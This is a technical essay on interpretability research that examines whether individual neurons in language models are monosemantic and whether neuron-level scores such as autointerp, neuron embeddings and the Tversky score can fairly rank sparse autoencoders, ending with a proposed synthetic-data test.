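Much of the early criticism concerned the lack of technical detail. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, supplied some of that detail on November 10. It covers a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it does not verify the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B.

They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range. This supports describing neurons mainly by their strong activations, as Cammarata does. However, a small rise in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute, so the weak activations are not negligible.

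The researchers then traced which earlier neurons caused each firing and which later neurons it affected. They grouped each neuron's firings by these causes and effects, and called each group a mode. Like Foote's neuron embeddings, this method compares the causes of a neuron's firings instead of the texts themselves, but it also takes the firings' effects into account. Most neurons had either one mode or one that was far more important than the rest. One of the paper's examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

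AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model could tell text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

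These results are much better than earlier ones for neurons. When Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the median detection score was only 0.53. The improvement suggests that earlier comparisons underestimated how well neurons can be described. It does not show that newer models have cleaner neurons, because the two scores come from different models and different parts of the activation range, and the new descriptions took much more work.

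However, a good description doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic. "Colorado, and occasionally tornadoes" may predict a neuron's firing very well because it lists two concepts. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important firings have a small number of functions, which is weaker than claiming that each neuron has one meaning.

### What a neuron writes

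A neuron can also look polysemantic when judged by the inputs that activate it but monosemantic when judged by what it adds to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it asks for the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

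In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure isn't comparable to Cammarata's 90%, because it concerns single firings. A neuron that fired on two unrelated kinds of text would not count towards the 1% if its contribution was coherent each time.

The John neuron is also a hard case for any definition. It has one effect, so a researcher interested in outputs would call it monosemantic. But under PS-Eval, different meanings of a word should have different latents, so using one unit for a program and an evangelist would be an error.

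### Sparse circuits

If neurons are a good unit of analysis, a short list of them should be enough to explain a behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tests this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers used four sets of such sentences, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb. For each set, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank units by their estimated effect on the model's preference, kept the top k as the circuit, and tested that circuit on 40 new pairs.

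They judged a circuit by two measures. For faithfulness, they set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and calculated

(preference with only the circuit − preference with no units) / (preference of the whole model − preference with no units)

"No units" means that every unit is set to its average. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's units set to their averages and the others left alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the whole model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one, and scores them equally when every unit is set to its average. If the gap is 4.5 points with the circuit alone and 0.5 with the rest of the model alone, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

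Circuits made of MLP neurons were somewhat larger than those made of SAE latents when units were ranked with integrated gradients, the usual method. A newer method, RelP, eliminated this difference. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when estimating each unit's effect, but the final test still uses the original model. With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

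Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the groups' supposed roles. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named capitals of other states. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of a set of 50 such questions.

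This is strong evidence that neurons can be useful units without an SAE. It weakens one argument for SAEs, that only learned latents can give small circuits. But the neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic. The agreement test uses only simple template sentences, so a neuron that fires on both plural subjects and Korean text would do as well on it as one that fires only on plural subjects. The 23 neurons in the Texas example are also not a fair sample, because the researchers chose them for their clear descriptions.

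If every behaviour had a circuit of 200 neurons, the model could have at most about 2,300 behaviours before some neurons had to take part in more than one. A neuron might take part in several behaviours because they share a concept or because the neuron is polysemantic, and circuit size is not enough to tell which. Monosemantic neurons could also form large circuits, since a behaviour may depend on thousands of narrow concepts.

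### How broad may one concept be?

Whether the cat-and-car neuron is monosemantic depends on whether "V shape" is an acceptable concept. The forum post *polysemanticity is a misnomer* describes an imaginary culture with separate words for gates for people and gates for vehicles. To its members, the English word "gate" might seem polysemantic. A comment on the earlier forum post about superposition uses entropy as an example. Someone who had never heard of entropy might see a neuron fire more when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and conclude that it responds to two unrelated things.

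How many units count as polysemantic depends on how broad a concept may be. With no limit, every unit would be monosemantic, because "whatever makes this unit fire" would count as a concept, while if concepts had to be very narrow, almost every unit would be polysemantic. Neuron-level measures differ in what sets the limit. For the MonoSemanticity score it is an image encoder, for autointerp it is the range of concepts a language model can come up with and put into words, and for tests with labelled data it is the choice of labels.

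The choice of concepts can reverse the ranking of two SAEs. Suppose a layer has perpendicular directions v, f and w for V shapes, fur and wheels. A cat's face produces the vector v + f, and the front of a car produces v + w. One SAE has a latent for each of the three attributes. Another has two latents, one along v + f for cats and one along v + w for cars, with thresholds that keep each from activating on the other's images. Both SAEs reconstruct both images exactly. Mencattini and colleagues' polysemanticity score P, for which 0 is best, depends entirely on which concepts are listed.

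| SAE | Latents active per image | P if the concepts are cat faces and car fronts | P if the concepts are V shapes, fur and wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Objects | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The V-shape latent is a mixture of cat and car when judged against a list of objects, and the cat latent is a mixture of V shape and fur when judged against a list of attributes. Most of the other measures would also favour one SAE over the other. The second SAE would score better on L0, and on measures that use labels such as "cat" and "car" or an encoder that groups pictures by object.

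New inputs offer a less arbitrary way to choose. The corner of a pool table has a V shape but no fur or wheels. The first SAE represents it with one latent, but the second doesn't represent it because both of its latents stay below their thresholds. If some later computation in the network treats pool tables, cats and cars alike, then "V shape" is a concept the network uses, whether or not people had a name for it. Testing this requires intervening on the network, because a score based only on the inputs that activate a unit can't show how the network uses that unit.

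## Can neuron-level measures tell a better sparse autoencoder from a worse one?

Most studies score an SAE by averaging the scores of its latents. Ranking SAEs by this average can place a worse one above a better one, even when every latent's score is accurate. This problem would remain even if researchers agreed on how broad one concept may be.

### The case for neuron-level measures

The main argument for neuron-level measures is that reconstruction error and L0 do not depend on what any latent stands for. People train SAEs to get monosemantic units, so it makes sense to check whether the units are monosemantic. Foote presents neuron embeddings as a more direct measure of this, and as a middle way between quick heuristics and slow manual inspection.

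Many of these measures also take little compute. Foote needed only a few hours on one GPU to process every neuron in GPT-2 small. The Tversky score compares images by the latents they activate. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average score for one SAE stayed at 0.084 whether they sampled 50 pairs of images per latent or 5,000. Scores for single units apply to both neurons and latents, and they show which latents need attention.

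Filus and Pokuciński found a link between average scores and the effect of removing latents. This is some evidence that averages reflect something about the whole SAE, although differences in sparsity may explain the link. In CLIP, the link disappeared as they removed more latents. For the Tversky score, the correlation fell from 0.86 with four latents removed to 0.16 with 32.

### Purity without recall

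Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images includes 10 wolves and 100 dogs, ten from each of ten breeds. One SAE has a single latent that fires on all the dogs and wolves. Another has ten latents, each of which fires only on the dogs of one breed.

| | Broad latent | Each breed latent |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs that activate it | 100 | 10 |
| Wolves that activate it | 10 | 0 |
| Precision for "dog" | 0.91 | 1.00 |
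| Recall for "dog" | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| F1 for "dog" | 0.95 | 0.18 |

A purity score depends only on how uniform a latent's activating inputs are, so the SAE with ten latents scores higher on purity even though its F1 score is much lower.

The detection version of autointerp behaves almost like a purity score here. Given the description "dogs", a perfect judge correctly classifies 91% of the images that activate the broad latent and all of the images that don't, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95. The same description is too broad for a breed latent, yet the judge's balanced accuracy is above 0.99. It correctly classifies all ten activating images, and the 90 other dogs it gets wrong are less than 1% of the images that don't activate the latent.

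F1 is also an unfair measure of the ten latents. Together they fire on every dog and no wolves, so a probe that used all ten would beat the broad latent. Each has an F1 of 1 when the labels are breeds. The SAE lacks only a single latent for dogs in general, which matters to someone who wants to use one latent to find or remove that concept.

The result would be worse if each of the ten latents fired on an arbitrary tenth of the dogs. Precision, recall and F1 for "dog" would be the same as in the table, but no latent would represent a breed or anything else. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test checks whether a latent fires on new inputs similar to those that already activate it, so it could distinguish this case from a split by breed. A poodle latent should fire on new pictures of poodles, whereas a latent that fires on an arbitrary tenth of the dogs would fire on only about a tenth of new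 dog pictures.

In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Most latents in the wider SAEs therefore respond to something consistent, but they miss more of the inputs they should respond to. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that sensitivity drops mainly for rare features. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, sensitivity to rare features fell from 0.65 to 0.59 as width rose from 3,072 to 12,288, and sensitivity to common ones fell from 1.00 to 0.96. The number of active latents also rose in that experiment, so width may not be the only cause.

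### What an average leaves out

Dead latents cause problems for any average, whether or not it includes them. If eight of the ten breed latents die, the average precision of the remaining two is still 1, although 80 dogs go undetected. Counting each dead latent as 0 lowers the average to 0.2, but deleting the dead latents would then raise it back to 1 without changing how the SAE works. Filus and Pokuciński average only over latents with a score above zero, which leaves out dead ones. Most of their SAEs had few dead latents, but in one, 12% were dead.

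Comparing SAEs of different widths raises a similar problem. If 3,000 of 4,000 latents are clean in one SAE and 40,000 of 64,000 in another, the narrower SAE has a larger share of clean latents (75% against 63%), but the wider one has far more of them. Neither the share nor the count measures how many different concepts the clean latents cover.

Later work by Zhang and Wang supports Smith and colleagues' objection to counting every latent equally. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance as its average share of the total activation on an input. In the median SAE they tested, the ten latents that fired most often, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the activation. In some SAEs, the figure was over 30%.

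Zhang and Wang sorted each SAE's latents into four groups by dominance. For each latent they tested, a language model read a description of it and ranked three texts by how strongly they should activate the latent. Guessing would get the order right 17% of the time. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. That gap is small, but it differs enough between designs to change their order, as these percentages show:

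| Design | Most dominant quarter | Average of all four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 65.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 63.1 |
| ReLU | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Gated | 60.8 | 59.5 |

TopK beats ReLU and Gated on the plain average but does worse than both on the latents that carry the most activation, so the ranking can depend on how the latents are weighted. Zhang and Wang did not match them for L0, so the table does not show which design is better.

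Another fault, which Zhang and Wang call sharding, occurs when latents have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample of text, and only 7 of those firings coincided. Yet adding either latent's decoder direction to the model's activations made the same word, "aim", more likely by a similar amount. Each latent could get a high score on its own, and only comparing them shows that they do much the same thing.

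An SAE with useless reconstructions could also do well on most of these scores, because they ignore the decoder. Autointerp scores did not change when Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions. The same must be true of neuron embeddings, which use only a latent's inputs and encoder weights, and of the Tversky and MonoSemanticity scores, which use only activations and the similarity of inputs.

### An audit based on rate and distortion

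Since an average can mislead, researchers want a way to detect bad measures without knowing a model's true concepts. Mencattini and colleagues base a test on their monotonicity theorem, which shows that allowing a higher rate (L0) or distortion (reconstruction error) never raises the lowest achievable polysemanticity. They therefore expect an SAE with both lower L0 and lower reconstruction error than another to be at least as polysemantic.

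The first of two checks is the violation rate V, which uses every pair of SAEs in which one is at least as good as the other on both L0 and error, and better on at least one. V is the share of these pairs in which the measure makes the better SAE look less polysemantic. A faithful measure should have a V of 0, and a random one would have 0.5.

The rank correlation ρ covers the whole set of SAEs. Mencattini and colleagues rank the SAEs by L0 and by error, add the two ranks, and correlate the sum with each SAE's polysemanticity under the measure. They reverse the sign so +1 is ideal.

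They applied both checks to published SAEBench scores for SAEs trained on Gemma. These are some of the results.

| Measure | V, TopK | ρ, TopK | V, ReLU | ρ, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autointerp | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.61 | −0.15 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| Feature splitting | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

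Autointerp did worst. Sparse probing and feature splitting agreed weakly with the prediction on TopK SAEs, but on ReLU SAEs sparse probing showed the opposite of what was predicted. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used measure clearly tracks polysemanticity and that autointerp may be unreliable.

### Does the criterion apply to trained SAEs?

The result for autointerp depends heavily on which SAEs form pairs. Among TopK SAEs of the same width, those with more active latents normally reconstruct better. One SAE then has the lower L0 and the other the lower error, so they do not form a pair. SAEBench's SAEs come in three widths, so nearly all the pairs must compare a wider SAE with a narrower one. In practice, the criterion requires wider SAEs to look more polysemantic. Karvonen and colleagues had already reported that autointerp scores generally rise with width, so autointerp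 was almost bound to fail this criterion.

The theorem does not support that requirement, because it describes only the best SAEs in a class. Suppose two concepts, i and j, are perpendicular. On 45% of inputs only i is present, on 45% only j, and on 10% both. Compare an SAE with one latent to an SAE that has two latents but can activate only one per input. Neither has biases, and each has the lowest error possible under these limits.

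| SAE | L0 | Error | True polysemanticity P |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, halfway between i and j | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Two latents, one along j and one 12 degrees from i | 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The SAE with two latents is far less polysemantic than the other, but by the criterion it should be at least as polysemantic, because it has the same L0 and a lower error. A perfect measure of polysemanticity would therefore have a V of 1 on this pair, the worst possible result.

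The theorem still holds in this example, because the lowest possible P rises as the limit on error tightens, but the one-latent SAE is far from the best possible. With an L0 of at most 1 and an error of at most 0.45, the lowest possible P is 0, because two latents exactly along i and j have an error of only 0.10. If the error has to be as low as that of the two-latent SAE in the table, the lowest possible P is 0.02.

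Differences in training cause the same problem. A half-trained SAE may have both worse reconstruction and more mixed latents than the finished one. A measure that correctly reflected this would violate the criterion.

Mencattini and colleagues describe the criterion as necessary but not sufficient for a good measure. However, a good measure need not meet it for trained SAEs that differ in width. The V of 0.89 means that in 89% of pairs, the SAE that did better on L0 and error also had the better autointerp score. This counts as agreement if low L0 and low error are taken as signs of quality.

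Wider SAEs may really have purer latents, as in the dog example, and still be worse at keeping a general concept in a single latent. The audit therefore does not show that autointerp misjudges individual latents.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison starts with SAEs of the same width and L0. For designs that use a sparsity penalty, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until the SAE reaches a target L0.

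Failing to match L0 can change a conclusion. In Zhang and Wang's language-model SAEs, the dominant latents of JumpReLU SAEs seemed no worse than the others. On synthetic data, where they controlled sparsity directly, JumpReLU had the largest gap of any design.

Researchers should compare SAEs over a range of L0, because a higher L0 tends to raise recall and lower precision. Tian and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma Scope, where SAEs of the same width had higher sensitivity when more latents were active. Researchers should also report a recall measure beside the purity score, because the sparsest SAE would often score best on purity alone. Measuring sensitivity would reveal latents that fire inconsistently, but researchers would also need labelled examples of dogs to find out whether "dog" has its own latent.

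SAEs of equal width can also have different numbers of working latents. At an L0 of 15, the Matryoshka SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on synthetic data had many latents that almost never fired, which seems to explain their poor results at that setting. A comparison should report how many latents are alive and how many the measure could score. It should also give the distribution of scores, with dominant latents shown separately, since two SAEs with the same average can differ greatly in the latents that matter most.

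Random controls show how much of a score an SAE can get without training. The trained SAE in Chanin's test beat the random one by only 0.10 on autointerp. The 0.02 difference between the two Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths is about a fifth of that gap, though it is small on the full scale from 0 to 1.

Scoring each SAE several times reduces noise, part of which comes from autointerp's random sample of latents. When Chanin kept the sample fixed, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002. Scoring each SAE five times with fresh samples would reduce the smallest reliable difference from 0.016 to about 0.006. Repeated scoring does not remove random variation between training runs, so a comparison of designs also needs several SAEs of each design, trained from different random seeds.

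### A test with known features

The most direct way to find out whether neuron-level measures can rank SAEs is to try them where the right ranking is known. Autointerp needs text, but neuron embeddings and the Tversky score need only activations. Both could therefore run on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data with 16,384 known features. The test could go as follows:

1. Train five SAE designs at the same width, at seven values of L0, with five random seeds each. Add an SAE built from the true features and one with random weights as controls.
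2. Match each latent to the true feature it most resembles, and record its precision and recall for that feature.
3. Compute the neuron-embedding distances and the Tversky score for the same latents.
4. Within each SAE, check whether the scores rank latents by precision. Then check whether the average scores rank SAEs with the same L0 by how well they recovered the true features.

The last step holds L0 fixed because a score that only tracked L0 could otherwise appear to work. Five designs form ten pairs at each L0, or 70 in all, and a score no better than chance would put about 35 in the right order. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report 15 to 20 minutes of training per SAE on one H100 GPU, so training 175 SAEs would take only about 50 hours.

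The correct ranking of SAEs depends partly on which ground truth researchers use. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths more variable, every design's decoder directions matched the true features better, but its latents became worse at detecting them. The test should report both direction match and detection. A score that tracked precision but neither of these would be useful for choosing latents within an SAE, but not for choosing between SAEs.

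Neuron embeddings will probably do badly on the standard data, because the features point in random directions and the individual axes have no meaning. Suppose two average inputs each contain 34 features and share only one, which a latent represents perfectly. If all the features are equally strong and orthogonal, the raw vectors have a cosine similarity of 1/34, or 0.03. Averaged over all rotations, the neuron embedding formula gives about 3/36, or 0.08.

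The distance between the two inputs is then 0.92, far above the 0.5 at which Foote stops merging clusters, so a perfect latent would look extremely polysemantic. A fair trial should therefore include a second dataset in which each feature uses only a few coordinates. If neuron embeddings worked on that dataset and failed on the standard one, researchers would know when to trust them.

The test could also expose a different weakness of the Tversky score, which can differ between two perfectly monosemantic latents because one represents a feature that occurs with others. In an SAE with an L0 of 25, suppose a perfect latent represents a feature unrelated to any other, and two inputs that activate it share no other active latents. Their similarity is 1/49, or 0.02. If another perfect latent represents "golden retriever", latents for "dog" and "animal" will also fire on both inputs, and the similarity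 is 3/47, or 0.06, about three times as high. SynthSAEBench has both kinds of feature, so researchers could use it to measure how much this matters.

No published study appears to have run this test. Chanin checked sparse probing and two concept-removal scores against known features but did not check neuron embeddings or the Tversky score. Filus and Pokuciński used only real images, whose true features are unknown.

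Zhang and Wang trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data and measured whether each latent fired only within a single known concept, without penalising it for missing part of that concept. The dominant latents were again less pure. But this purity measure relies on the known concepts, so the experiment could not show whether a measure that doesn't use them would rank the SAEs correctly.
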